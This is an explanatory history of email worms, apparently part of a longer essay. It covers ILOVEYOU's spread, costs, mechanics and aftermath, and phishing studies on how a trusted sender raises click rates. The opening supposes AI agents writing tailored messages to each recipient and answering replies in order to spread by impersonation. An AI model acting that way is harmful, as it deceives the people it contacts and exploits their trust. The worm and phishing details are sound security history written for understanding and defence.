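# Email worms that spread by human trust, from ILOVEYOU to persuasive AI agents

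## What an email worm is and what happened in May 2000

An email worm, or mass-mailer, is a program that spreads by emailing copies of itself to addresses it finds on an infected computer. The copies travel as attachments and usually do nothing until a recipient opens them. The best-known email worm appeared on 4 May 2000 with the subject line ILOVEYOU. It spread from the Philippines around the world within a day, and newspapers soon called it the Love Bug.

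Getting a program to run on a stranger's computer generally takes either an exploit or social engineering. An exploit uses a flaw in software to make it do something its makers did not intend. Social engineering is deceiving or persuading a person into doing what the attacker wants. ILOVEYOU relied on social engineering, since people ran it because it came from someone they knew. A worm's payload is what it does to a computer apart from spreading. ILOVEYOU's payload overwrote pictures and other files and tried to install a program that stole passwords. Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access, is similar, but phishers have to send the messages themselves, while an email worm makes each victim's computer send the next batch.

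An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks in several steps. ILOVEYOU sent everyone the same one-line note, but an agent with an email account can write a different message to each recipient and answer the replies. The old worms are therefore a natural first comparison when asking whether AI agents could spread by persuasion or impersonation.

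### Worm or virus

People who dealt with ILOVEYOU in 2000 disagreed about what to call it. A virus is usually defined as a program that copies itself from file to file on one computer, and a worm as one that sends itself across a network. Computerworld's *'Love' Bug Damage Could Hit US$1 Billion* (2000) called it a "virus-worm hybrid". Some people use "worm" only for programs that spread without human help, such as the Internet Worm of 1988, which would exclude a program that needs someone to click on it. CERT/CC (2000), the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of computer attacks, called it a worm in its advisory. Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of the US Congress, told a Senate subcommittee that it was both a virus and a worm, because it spread through networks and also destroyed files (Brock, 2000, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*).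 "Email worm" is a fair name for a program that emails itself to others but needs a person to open it.

### Earlier mass-mailers

The idea was already more than twelve years old in May 2000. In December 1987, a student in Clausthal, West Germany, wrote a short script for IBM mainframes that drew a Christmas tree on the screen in text characters. Meanwhile, it read the files that listed the user's correspondents and sent each of them a copy. The script, named CHRISTMA EXEC on machines that limited file names to eight letters, spread from the European academic network to its American counterpart and then to IBM's internal network, where the traffic clogged the lines. Recipients had to run the script themselves, but they had little reason to suspect a December greeting from a colleague.

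Melissa followed in March 1999. Spivack's *'ILOVEYOU'* (2025) describes it as a document that promised risqué content. Once opened, it mailed itself to the first 50 entries in the victim's address book. Estimates of its reach range from about 300,000 computers in the United States (E-Commerce Times, *'Love' Virus Damage Could Top $1B*) to a million worldwide. ILOVEYOU mailed itself to every entry in every address book, which Brock gave as one reason it spread so much faster. The other was that Melissa came out on a weekend and ILOVEYOU on a Thursday. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, received 750,000 messages from Melissa and 7 million from ILOVEYOU.

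### Thursday, 4 May 2000

The worm came from Manila, and its creator later said that he sent the first copy to someone in Singapore. Accounts differ on the time. *'Love Bug' Snarls E-mail Worldwide* (Krane and Noack, 2000) reported that the worm surfaced in Hong Kong late on Wednesday, while *Love Letter Worm Rated Most Damaging Ever* (Computerworld, 2000) put the launch at about 3 a.m. on Thursday, Eastern US time, or mid-afternoon in Manila. The later time is hard to believe because offices in Western Europe were opening by then and the damage there was already becoming visible.

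The outbreak spread west from Asia as the working day began in each time zone. Office workers found their inboxes full of messages that had arrived overnight from people further east. When they opened some of these messages, the worm mailed itself to everyone in their address books. It reached Europe at about nine in the morning local time and the American east coast a few hours later.

Many organisations responded by disconnecting their email or networks. Ford, General Motors and Microsoft shut down their email for a time, according to Ruston (2000), in *Computer Virus Impact*, a Voice of America dispatch from the following day. The British Parliament also closed its email, and organisations including AT&T, the *Washington Post* and ABC News took networks offline for hours. Some organisations had to disconnect because the volume of mail had overwhelmed their servers, while others did so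 to keep out new copies while they cleaned up. The US Federal Reserve acted as a precaution. Its staff had opened only a handful of the messages, but it stopped accepting mail from the internet at about 9:30 a.m. Its headquarters began accepting mail again by 5 p.m., after installing updated antivirus software. Employees used the telephone and fax machine in the meantime, as Malphrus (2000), in *The "I Love You" computer virus and the financial services industry*, told the same subcommittee. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million copies, and some of its divisions went up to six days without normal email.

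The time difference should have helped the Americans, and it did help banks with Asian branches, several of which protected their systems before opening for business. Brock testified that a private alert centre run by the financial industry posted a warning for its members at about 3 a.m. Eastern time. That time is less certain than the later ones. Donelan (2000) tried to put every public alert in order for a mailing list of network operators in *Time line for love bug alerts*, but could not verify the 3 a.m. time or establish who had received the warning. The earliest message he could date was a newsgroup posting from Britain at 4:57 a.m. Eastern.

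The government was slower to respond. The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center, whose job was to warn the country of such attacks, heard about the worm from someone in private industry at 5:45 a.m. Its staff spent the next two hours looking for confirmation and found almost none. At 7:40 two Defense Department sources reported that the worm was in the department's own systems, and the centre then alerted the office responsible for warning civilian agencies. By Donelan's reckoning, the Associated Press ran a story from Hong Kong at 8:54. The centre posted its first public notice, a single paragraph, at 11 a.m. and gave no advice on dealing with the worm until 10 p.m.

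The centre checked first because antivirus companies were identifying 20 to 30 new viruses a day, most of them harmless. The delay still hurt the agencies. Brock's office asked 20 of them how they had first heard about the worm. Twelve had learned from their own users, and only two from the office that was supposed to tell them. Seven of the 20 escaped widespread infection, largely because they didn't use Microsoft Outlook, the only email program through which the worm could mail itself.

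### The author and the law

Investigators traced the stolen passwords to an email address registered in the Philippines, and from there to an apartment in Manila. On 8 May officers raided it and arrested Reomel Ramones, a 27-year-old bank worker. They found no computer but did find a disk with code similar to the worm's, according to Cluley's *Memories of the Love Bug worm*. Suspicion soon moved to his girlfriend's brother, Onel de Guzman, a student at AMA Computer College, which had rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords. De Guzman answered "It is possible" when reporters at a press conference that week asked whether he might have released the worm by accident.

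He said little more in public for almost twenty years. In 2019 the journalist Geoff White found him running a phone repair stall in a Manila shopping mall, and de Guzman admitted that he had written the worm by himself. White published the interview in 2020 in the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* and at greater length in Computer Weekly's *Revealed*. De Guzman said he had been too poor to pay for internet access. Dial-up access required a password, so he wrote a program to steal other people's. At first he sent it only to Filipinos he met in chat rooms, because he could use only local passwords. In the spring of 2000 he added code that mailed copies to a victim's contacts. *Interview with the Author of the 2000 Love Bug Virus* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a later account of the interview, which adds that he considered internet access close to a human right and did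 not think the password holders had lost anything.

The rejected thesis and the password-stealing payload support his account of his motive. His claim that he never meant the worm to spread far is harder to accept. By his own account, he chose a title that would appeal to people anywhere and sent the first copy abroad, to a place whose passwords he could not have used at home.

No court ever tried him. The Philippines had no law against computer hacking, so police who had been watching the apartment since the Saturday could not act at once, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported on the day of the arrest. Prosecutors tried to use a law aimed mainly at credit card fraud and a charge of malicious mischief, but dropped the case in August 2000 because they lacked evidence to support either. In June, the Philippine president had signed a law that covered hacking, but it could not be applied to acts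 committed in May.

### How many computers

The best-documented count came from organisations that reported to CERT/CC. By 6 p.m. on the first day, the reports covered more than 420,000 machines, and by 5 p.m. on 8 May, more than 650 sites had reported over 500,000 affected systems. The true number must be higher, because many victims never reported to CERT/CC. But the total rose by only about a fifth in four days, which suggests that much of the spread was over by the first evening, or at least that sites had stopped reporting.

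Popular accounts usually give a figure ninety times as large. The BBC article describes the worm as "reportedly infecting 45 million machines" within 24 hours, and Spivack repeats the number without the "reportedly". The number comes from Samir Bhavnani, an analyst at the California research firm Computer Economics, who told Voice of America on 5 May that about 45 million people had *received* the email. A few days later the same firm estimated that 47 million people had received it on the first day and 1.9 million, or about 4%, had opened the attachment, as reported in BetaNews' *Love Bug Losses Estimated At $6.7 Bil, Still Mounting* (2000). Retellings changed the recipients into infected machines. The security specialist Brian Martin was already treating the 45 million as a count of victims in June 2000, and found it "difficult to believe" (Martin (2000), in *Social aspects of the Love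 Bug virus*).

Not every large number came from Bhavnani. News On 6's *Computer networks, popular files killed by virus disguised as love* (2000) reported tens of millions of infected computers on 4 May itself, and E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Mobilizes Against Future Viruses* put the computers affected at 82 million. Neither named a source for its count. Surveys of users found a more limited spread. Pew Research Center's *The Love Bug* described the number of American internet users afflicted as "surprisingly small". *Businesses, Not Homes, Hit Hardest By Virus* (Olavsrud, 2000) reported a poll, paid for by the antivirus company Symantec, in which about 26 percent of people with internet access at work said that the worm had reached their company. The worm could reach a company without any employee opening the file.

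The 1.9 million figure is one firm's estimate, with no published method. A careful estimate is that the worm affected at least half a million computers and that perhaps two million people ran it on the first day. Nobody has shown that tens of millions of people ran it that day.

### What it cost

Computer Economics was also the source of the two most quoted damage figures, 10 billion and 6.7 billion dollars. Bhavnani gave the first on 5 May as a forecast for the coming week. He told Ruston that he had taken the 45 million recipients, assumed that about half had suffered a significant delay in their work, and put the median cost at 100 dollars per user. That gives 2.25 billion dollars, which matches the "more than two billion" he claimed for the first day. The rest of the 10 billion was projected. According to Martin, the firm predicted that losses would grow by 1 to 1.5 billion dollars a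 day until the worm was gone, and six more days at that rate bring the total to between 8 and 11 billion.

The forecast did not hold, and on 9 May the firm's estimate was 6.7 billion, again calculated by multiplying recipients by a median cost. Around the same time it was also reported to have lowered its figure from 10 billion to about 8.7 billion, and a later Computer Economics table, *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001*, gave 8.75 billion. Other publications kept repeating the earlier figures. The Associated Press was still printing "up to $10 billion" at the end of May 2000, and *Networking can be hazardous* (Ball, 2001), a *Nature* news article, gave the 6.7 billion figure without indicating who had calculated it.

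None of these totals is based on accounting records. If the assumed 100 dollars were 50, the estimate of the first day's damage would halve. Peter Tippett of ICSA.net, the other company supplying estimates to the press, projected about 950 million dollars in damage for businesses in North America. Martin thought both firms were too eager to promote their statistics, and he could find no verifiable explanation for how the totals grew. Brock cited a range from 100 million to over 10 billion dollars and said his office had no basis for choosing a figure within it. Malphrus called the press figures "guestimates" and reported that the Federal Reserve had found no measurable effect on the economy.

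A good part of the worm's real costs came from the response to it. White judged in Computer Weekly that organisations did more damage by sealing off their networks than the worm did, which fits an estimation method that counted delayed workers and ignored ruined files. Some agencies recorded what the clean-up took. The Department of Labor spent more than 1,600 employee hours and 1,200 contractor hours. The Veterans Health Administration spent about 240 hours, despite its 7 million messages. The US Army counted 2,258 infected workstations and estimated the cost at 79,200 dollars, or about 35 dollars a machine.

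## How ILOVEYOU ran without a software exploit

Every infected email carried the worm's code in readable form, so specialists could study it within hours. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California at Davis, went through it routine by routine in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm* (9 May 2000). Nick FitzGerald, an antivirus consultant in New Zealand, wrote an independent analysis the same week, *When Love came to Town* (2000). Their accounts and the CERT/CC advisory agree on almost every step from the arrival of one copy to the sending of the next.

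### From the inbox to the double-click

The message had the subject ILOVEYOU and one line of text, "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me." The subject, the text and the attachment's name were the lure, the part of a message meant to make the recipient act. CERT/CC warned that recipients would most likely recognise the sender.

The attachment was called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. In Windows, the letters after the last full stop in a file's name show its type. A .txt file contains plain text and is harmless to open. The .vbs ending marks a program written in Visual Basic Script, a Microsoft language for automating tasks. Windows hid the endings it recognised by default, so the program appeared as LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT and could pass for a text file. According to CERT/CC's *Exploitation of Hidden File Extensions* (2000), ILOVEYOU was the first major attack to use this disguise.

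It isn't clear how many victims the disguise fooled. Windows Explorer, the program for browsing files, hid the .vbs ending, but most victims first saw the file in Outlook. In the mailing-list post *Re: Invisible file extensions on Windows*, FitzGerald (2001) argued that people had wrongly assumed Outlook hid endings too, and said none of his tests supported the idea. He did find that some parts of Outlook cut off names longer than a dozen or so characters, which would have removed both the .TXT and the .vbs. Harkless (2001) replied that he believed Microsoft had changed Outlook after the outbreak, and that FitzGerald had probably not tried an older copy. Neither reported testing the versions victims used in May 2000.

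Seeing the full file name might not have helped much. LA Weekly's *Microsoft Loves You to Death*, published soon after the outbreak, said few people had known until then that a .vbs file could do harm.

When the recipient double-clicked the attachment, Windows looked up the file's ending in the registry, the database where it keeps its settings, and started the program listed for that ending (Cerberus Security Team, 2000). A .txt file opened in Notepad, which displayed the text, but a .vbs file went to the Windows Scripting Host, which carried out the instructions in the file. According to *The Love Bug virus 20 years on* (Ducklin, 2020), people used the same double-click to read a document and to run a program, and Outlook did not warn them which they were about to do. FitzGerald thought that most email programs probably gave less warning about attachments than Microsoft Word gave about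 documents containing macros, the small embedded programs that Melissa had used.

Bishop wrote that some email programs might run the script automatically, but he named none. FitzGerald wrote that the victim had to run it deliberately. Keith Rhodes of the General Accounting Office agreed, telling a House subcommittee on 10 May that people who did not run the attachment only needed to delete the message (Rhodes, 2000, *Information Security*).

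### Copying and mailing

The script first saved three copies of itself on the hard disk. It named two of them MSKernel32.vbs and Win32DLL.vbs, to resemble parts of Windows, and added registry entries so that both would run whenever the computer started. Bishop expected a hurried search to miss them. The third copy kept the love-letter name and served as the attachment for outgoing mail. Bishop placed two of the copies in the top folder of the disk, but FitzGerald and a same-day analysis, *ILOVEYOU worm* (Levy, 2000), both put them in the Windows system folder. They are probably right, since one of the start-up entries Bishop listed points to that folder.

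The script also changed a setting that could have made the scripting host stop any script that ran too long. This mattered because mailing a large address book and searching several disks could take a while.

The script then mailed itself through Outlook, which Microsoft had designed so that other programs could control it. It went through every address list that Outlook could reach and checked the registry for a record of an earlier message to each address. If it found none, it sent a message with the usual subject and text and a copy of itself attached, then recorded the address. Someone who appeared on several lists therefore received only one copy from each victim. Melissa had sent one message per address list, while ILOVEYOU sent a separate message to every address. FitzGerald suggested that this might explain why ILOVEYOU seemed to affect mail servers more.

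Because of these records, the worm could run at every start-up and send copies only to contacts the victim had added since it last ran. But a company directory with thousands of names would add thousands of entries to the registry. Bishop warned that the registry could fill up, which might crash programs or Windows itself.

Bishop found a bug in this part of the code. The script went through an address list only if the list had more entries than the script had recorded on its previous run. On the first run there was no recorded number, so the script used 1 and sent no mail to the contact in a single-entry list. The worm would also have missed a new contact who replaced a deleted one, because the total stayed the same. The bug can hardly have slowed the outbreak, since a list with one entry would have produced only one message.

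### Files, passwords and chat

The worm mailed itself first, then searched every hard disk and network drive the computer could reach. It replaced other scripts, web style sheets and JPEG pictures with copies of itself, so that a picture called holiday.jpg became a program called holiday.jpg.vbs. If the computer hid file endings, the new file still appeared as holiday.jpg, and opening it ran the worm again. A colleague who had never received the email could run the worm by opening one of these files on a shared drive. CERT/CC listed this as a separate way of catching it.

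Victims could rarely recover the pictures without a backup, because the worm wrote its own code over each one before deleting it. FitzGerald noted that all this writing to disk also made other deleted data more likely to be lost. The worm left MP3 files intact, but hid them and put a copy of itself next to each one under a similar name. Many early reports nevertheless said that the worm had deleted the MP3s, and Ducklin still described them as overwritten twenty years later. FitzGerald described panicked users double-clicking on their "lost" songs and running the worm over and over.

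The password theft took more steps and mostly failed. The worm changed the start page of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, to one of four addresses at a Philippine internet provider, each leading to a program called WIN-BUGSFIX.exe. Bishop pointed out that the name suggested a repair for Windows. When the victim next opened the browser, it would ask whether to save or run the file. If the victim saved it, the worm would find it at the next start-up, arrange for it to run from then on and set the start page to blank. The program then collected user names and passwords that Windows had stored and emailed them to an address in the Philippines. It did not work on the original version of Windows 95 without certain updates. The provider also removed the file early in the outbreak, and FitzGerald concluded that few victims received a working copy.

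The worm could also spread through Internet Relay Chat, a then-popular system for group conversations. If it found mIRC, a common program for using these chats, it added instructions to the program's settings file that made mIRC offer a web page containing the worm to anyone who joined a channel the victim was in. This route also needed the recipient's consent. The page asked them to press "Yes" to enable ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that gave web pages access to the rest of the computer, and pressing it let the page rebuild the worm on their disk. To discourage people from removing the added instructions, the worm began them with a warning that editing the file would damage Windows, falsely signed with the name of mIRC's author.

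### What "no exploit" means

Levy, who ran Bugtraq, a mailing list on which researchers published software flaws, wrote on 4 May that the worm would not normally belong there because it "exploits no new flaws". Scott Culp, a program manager at Microsoft's security response centre, went further, telling Reuters that the worm did not involve any security vulnerability in Outlook and that people could write viruses for any platform. A Linux user copied his remarks to another mailing list and told readers to "prepare to gag". The antivirus company Kaspersky has since agreed with Culp, describing the worm as using only standard functions.

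Culp was right by the usual definition of an exploit, because Microsoft had intended every function that the worm used. Windows was designed to hide familiar file extensions, the scripting host to run scripts, and Outlook to let other programs read its address lists and send mail. The setting that hid the .vbs extension worked as designed, and users could turn it off, although eWeek's *When Windows Caught the LoveBug* attributes the hiding to a "flawed Microsoft algorithm". Ducklin noted that Windows still hid extensions by default in 2020, which suggests that Microsoft did not consider this a bug.

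The software was still partly to blame, because each of these functions was a design choice. Windows could have shown the full names of files that were programs. Outlook could have refused to start a script from an email, or asked the user before letting another program send hundreds of messages. Any one of these changes would have made the worm easier to notice or harder to spread, and Microsoft later restricted what Outlook would do. Cerberus described such worms as relying on the default configuration of an ordinary Windows computer and "a little help from the user", which is fairer than blaming only the user or only Microsoft.

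A software maker can usually fix a flaw without removing anything customers want. ILOVEYOU did not rely on a flaw, so blocking it meant giving up a feature. CERT/CC advised people to turn off the Windows Scripting Host, but warned that they might lose functions they needed. Bishop suggested blocking access to the address lists for scripts run from Outlook, but said he did not know how much less useful this would make Outlook.

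### The "discretionary Trojan horse"

Bishop called a program like ILOVEYOU a "discretionary Trojan horse". A Trojan horse is a program that looks useful or harmless but secretly does something else with the permissions of the person who runs it. "Discretionary" refers to discretionary access control, the common arrangement in which users decide who may read or change their files. Under it, a program generally receives all the permissions of the person who starts it, so if that person may read the address book, send email and delete pictures, the program may too.

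*Trojan Horse Resistant Discretionary Access Control* (Mao, Li and colleagues) attributes this weakness to the assumption that only one party is responsible for each request a program makes. The recipient who double-clicked the attachment and the author in Manila who wrote it were both responsible for each message ILOVEYOU sent, but Windows treated the request to send it as coming from the recipient alone.

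Bishop considered several defences, including a system that treats everything arriving by email as data and refuses to run it until a trusted user turns it into a program. But the trusted user was the recipient, and Bishop observed that recipients had done exactly that when they double-clicked the attachment. A defence that depends on the user's permission fails if someone tricks the user into giving it.

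Bishop had more hope for a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only a few files and other programs. A script in a sandbox could not have used Outlook or deleted the victim's pictures, even after a double-click. But a sandbox also stops legitimate programs, such as software updates, from working. He therefore proposed combining it with digital signatures, which show who produced a program. Signed programs could then get more access, while unsigned ones would stay fully restricted.

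This argument did not depend on Windows, and Bishop concluded that "any system can be affected" by a program of this kind. ILOVEYOU itself could not run on Unix, which had no Visual Basic interpreter. It could have worked only partly on a Macintosh, which had no registry to hold its records, so it would have mailed the same people each time it ran. But the Macintosh had its own scripting language, AppleScript, with many of the same capabilities. A worm for Unix could have used Perl or the ordinary command language to read people's address lists. Without an administrator's permissions, it could not have set itself to run when the machine started, but it could have done so for whenever the victim logged in.

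In June 2001 the antivirus company F-Secure recorded a Macintosh worm called Mac.Simpsons, an AppleScript program that promised hundreds of secret episodes of *The Simpsons*. If a recipient opened the attachment, the worm copied itself to the folder of programs that run at start-up and, IT World Canada reported, mailed itself to everyone in the victim's Outlook Express or Entourage address book. Bishop was therefore right that such a worm could work on a Macintosh. The Christmas tree script of 1987 had already shown much the same on IBM mainframes.

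Culp was right that people can write viruses for any platform, but his further claim, that a Macintosh or Unix version would be as virulent as ILOVEYOU, is less convincing. A worm that runs on only one kind of computer can spread only to contacts who use that kind too, and a worm for Windows and Outlook had far more computers to infect. Carey Nachenberg of Symantec made this point the day after the outbreak, in an article excerpted in *Outlook vulnerability feeds MS flames* (Webster, 2000). He said that computers became "extremely vulnerable to attack" when over 90% of them ran the same software. IT World Canada likewise thought Mac.Simpsons less likely to overwhelm mail servers because there were fewer Macs.

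### Klez, a worm that did use a flaw

Klez, an email worm that appeared in October 2001, exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that let it run without the recipient opening an attachment. Outlook used Internet Explorer components to display emails formatted as web pages. Each part of such an email carries a label stating its content type. Internet Explorer normally asked before opening an attachment that might be dangerous, but it opened certain types without asking. If an attacker gave a program the label of one of these types, Internet Explorer would run it. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-06 Automatic Execution of Embedded MIME Types* (2001) warned that viewing the message was enough to run the program.

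Microsoft (2001) published a patch for this unintended behavior in versions 5.01 and 5.5 of the browser on 29 March, about six months before Klez appeared. Many people had not installed it. On their computers, Klez tried to run as soon as they opened or previewed the message, even if they didn't open the attachment, according to the Microsoft guidance reprinted in ITPro Today's *JSI Tip 6197*.

On a patched computer, Klez could run only if the recipient opened the attachment, so it still needed social engineering. Some of its messages claimed that the attachment was a security update from Microsoft or a cure for Klez itself. ILOVEYOU always needed the recipient to open its attachment, so it could infect even a computer with every available update.

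### How much worse it could have been

Bishop concluded that the worm "did not apply any new techniques, and could have done far more damage". FitzGerald called it "trivial" as a virus and thought its mailing routine seemed inspired by Melissa's. CERT/CC described the hidden file ending as new to attacks of this size, but the trick required no technical skill. Rhodes told Congress that ILOVEYOU showed attack tools "becoming increasingly sophisticated", which is hard to reconcile with Bishop's or FitzGerald's analysis of the code.

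There is also good reason to accept Bishop's view of the damage. The worm destroyed pictures and scripts but left word-processing documents, spreadsheets and the files Windows needed to start intact. Rhodes himself described the harm to computers as relatively limited, though he mentioned a variant that reportedly overwrote system files as well. A more destructive payload might not have slowed the first wave of copies, because the script finished mailing before it touched the victim's files. Levy pointed out on the first day that the worm fetched its password stealer from the web, so whoever controlled the address could have replaced it with another program at any time.

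Making these changes would not have taken much skill. Bishop had prepared a complete version of the code with his own comments, but decided not to publish it because he feared that an attacker could turn the worm into "something far nastier" by changing only the payload and the program it downloaded.

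## Why people opened the messages

The spread of ILOVEYOU depended on how recipients interpreted the message. A trust cue is a feature of a message, such as a familiar sender, that leads the recipient to believe it is safe. Email worms have mostly relied on a known sender, an expected kind of message, authority, curiosity and urgency. Researchers have measured the effect of a known sender fairly well, but the effects of the other factors much less well.

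### How a worm comes to have a known sender

A known sender is someone the recipient already deals with. A message of an expected kind resembles the mail the recipient usually gets, such as an invoice sent to an accounts office. Authority comes from the sender's position, so it can work on people who have never met the sender. Curiosity and urgency are only loosely trust cues, because neither makes a message look safe. A curious recipient wants to see what is inside, and one who believes an account will close tonight doesn't want to take the time to check.

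ILOVEYOU relied on curiosity and a sender the recipient knew. It did not appeal to authority or urgency, and most people did not expect a love letter from a colleague or supplier. The oddness may even have helped by giving them a reason to look.

To pose as a known sender, an attacker usually has to find out whom the target knows, then forge that person's address or break into their account. An address-book worm avoids this work by mailing itself from the victim's own account. ILOVEYOU's messages came from genuine senders, so there was no forged address for a recipient or filter to detect. De Guzman knew nothing about most of these senders, but the message's words "coming from me" fitted all of them. When a recipient opened the attachment, the worm mailed itself to the people in that recipient's address book, who also saw a sender they knew.

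Some recipients had more reason than others to trust the sender. Address books include mailing lists, suppliers and people the owner wrote to once, and a company directory may list thousands of colleagues the owner has never met. Some people also received the same love letter from several colleagues in one morning, which ought to have made them suspicious.

### Friends and strangers at Indiana University

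Nearly every copy of ILOVEYOU came from someone who had the recipient's address, so the outbreak can't show how much the sender's name mattered. Measuring that requires sending the same message under different names, as Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues did with Indiana University students in April 2005 (*Social Phishing*, 2005). They compared their method to ILOVEYOU's use of address books, but they had to collect the relationships themselves, using simple programs to copy friend lists from social network sites. This gave them tens of thousands of relationships, and they kept the people who also appeared in the university's address book.

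The targets were students aged 18 to 24. According to Schneier (2007), in *Phishing Studies*, the message consisted of "hey, check this out!" and a link that seemed to lead to a university site. One group received it from a friend's forged address, and a control group received it from an invented person with a university address. The link led to whuffo.com, which asked for the student's university user name and password. The researchers counted a success only when a student entered a valid password, which they checked against the university's login system without storing it.

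Of the 487 students who received the message from a "friend", 349 (72%) entered their passwords, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who received it from the invented person. The 95% confidence intervals were 68 to 76% and 9 to 23%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The message itself gave recipients almost nothing to judge, so the experiment isolates the effect of the sender's name.

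Jagatic and colleagues suspected that the invented sender's university address and the university-looking link had raised the control group's rate. The experiment compared a friend with an unknown member of the same university, and the gap would probably have been wider with a sender from outside.

The 72% is harder to apply to other people. The researchers chose students who had published a good deal about themselves online, and described the sample as representing typical phishing victims, not typical students. All the students were young and attended the same university. They had chosen to list their friendships publicly, and many contacts in an office address book are weaker ties than those. The students also had to type a password into a website, while ILOVEYOU's victims only had to double-click a file.

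Technology students gave up their passwords least often, at 36% when the message seemed to come from a friend. The sender made the largest difference among science students. Of the 96 who got a message that seemed to come from a friend, 77 fell for it, while none of the 17 who got one from a stranger did, although 17 people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Overall, 77% of women entered their passwords, compared with 65% of men. Men did so more often when the message seemed to come from a woman (68%) than from another man (53%).

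Students who entered their passwords saw a false notice that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. Many came back and entered them again, some more than 80 times according to the 2005 preprint of *Social Phishing*. The 2007 published version gives only "a large number of times". The browser showed an address outside the university on every visit. Jagatic and colleagues concluded that a friend's name had led people to overlook clues they could have noticed.

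The researchers had also planned to test a message that a friend forwarded from a group of friends, which they expected to work better. A coding error sent each message to the wrong person, so students received mail that they appeared to have written to someone else. Some thought it was an email virus. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their passwords.

Afterwards the researchers explained the experiment to everyone involved and opened a blog for comments. It received 440 posts in three days, and none of the writers admitted to being fooled. Many insisted that someone must have broken into their email accounts, because they did not know how easily a sender's address can be forged. Jagatic and colleagues took the denials as a sign that surveys greatly underestimate phishing. They cite a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 3% of people said they had given up financial or personal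 information.

The 72% is also far higher than the open rate for ILOVEYOU, which Computer Economics roughly estimated at 4% of recipients. A large gap makes sense because the students received one message each, all within three minutes, before anyone had warned them. Many ILOVEYOU recipients, by contrast, had already heard about the worm from a colleague or on the news, or had several copies in their inbox.

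### An order from a colonel

People sometimes follow emailed instructions from a sender they don't know. In spring 2004, the United States Military Academy at West Point sent a fake email to 512 of its roughly 4,200 cadets, picked at random from every company and year. Aaron Ferguson, a visiting professor from the National Security Agency who designed the exercise, described it in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*. The email, sent under the name of Colonel Robert Melville, told each cadet to click a link to check a problem with their grade report. Cadets could have spotted the fake because the academy's address book didn't list Melville, and the email placed his office on the seventh floor of a building they often visited, which has no seventh floor.

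About 80% of the West Point cadets clicked the link in the email. Among first-year cadets the figure was 90%, despite their four hours of computer security classes. One cadet said afterwards that the email had "looked suspicious but it was from an Army colonel". Ferguson blamed a habit at West Point of acting on any email from a colonel. He told Government Executive (*Hooked by Hackers*, 2006) that cadets who see that rank click on the link and "deal with the consequences later".

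The sender's rank cannot account for the whole 80%. No group of cadets received the same message from someone without a rank, so the exercise did not measure how much the rank added. The message also arrived three weeks before the end of term, when cadets were expecting news about their grades. Another cadet said that any email containing the word "grade" got immediate attention. By coincidence, the academy's commandant had emailed the seniors three days earlier to tell them to come and check their grade reports. Ferguson doubted that this had much effect, because the second- and third-year cadets, who had not received that email, clicked about as often.

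Jagatic and colleagues described their 72% as consistent with the West Point result, which they gave as 80% of 400 cadets, but Ferguson reported that 512 cadets received the message and more than 400 clicked. The comparison is loose because clicking on a link is a smaller step than entering a password, and the colonel was a stranger to all the cadets. A single exercise without a control group also provides little evidence of what the security classes achieved. Later trials of anti-phishing training tested that directly.

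### Phishing from a colleague's real account

The Indiana researchers forged the sender's address, but an attacker who has stolen an employee's password can send phishing messages from the employee's real account, which is closer to what ILOVEYOU did. Ho, Cidon and colleagues searched for such attacks in 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations between April and October 2018 (*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, 2019). All the organisations were customers of Barracuda Networks, a security company that took part in the research. The search and the organisations' own reports identified 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. Attackers had used them to send phishing messages to 101,276 people, of whom 41,740 worked at the same organisation as the account's owner.

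Ho and colleagues could not see who had typed in a password, so they inferred which accounts had been captured. They counted an account as captured if it received a phishing message from an already captured account and later sent phishing messages itself. The two sets of messages also had to be clearly related, for example by sharing a subject line and being sent within two days of each other. By this test, 17 of the 154 accounts led to the capture of at least 23 others in total. The median was one new account for every 542 colleagues who received a message, and the most successful attacker needed only 26. That median can only describe the 17 successful accounts, since the other 137 captured nobody. Counting all 41,740 colleagues who received a message, the rate was about one in 1,800.

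One in 1,800 is far below Indiana's 72%, partly because of how the study counted successes. Ho and colleagues counted a recipient who gave up a password only if an attacker then used that account for more phishing, and they could not count attacks that nobody reported or detected. They said their method probably underestimated the attackers' success, but a few missed cases could not explain such a large difference.

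The recipients' relationship to the sender probably explains more of it. In 63 of the 154 cases, the attacker wrote to a wide range of people with little connection to the account's owner, and in 39, to large numbers of people across the organisation. Only 44 attackers wrote to a substantial share of the people the owner had recently emailed. Most recipients may therefore never have dealt with the person whose address they saw, whether that person worked at their own company or elsewhere. Such a sender is closer to the invented student in Indiana's control group than to a friend. The study had no comparison group of messages from outsiders, so it cannot show how much a colleague's address helped.

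The attackers mostly sent the kinds of messages people expect to receive. Nearly all their emails either announced a shared document or added some urgency by warning of a problem with the recipient's account. The emails were so alike that together they used only 444 different common English words. The attackers could have read the account owner's old mail and written something personal, but only 13 of 180 incidents had content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed the recipient by name. Ho and colleagues thought that generic messages may have worked well enough that personalising them wasn't worth the effort.

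Some recipients wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine. Of the 154 hijacked accounts, 107 received at least one such reply. In 27 of those cases, the attacker answered with messages such as "Yes, have you checked it yet?" or assured the recipient that the document was safe to open. Because a reply to a hijacked account reaches the attacker, this check can make a false message more convincing. ILOVEYOU could not generate replies, and a recipient who wrote to the apparent sender would have reached the account's real owner.

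### Kournikova, Sircam and the forged senders

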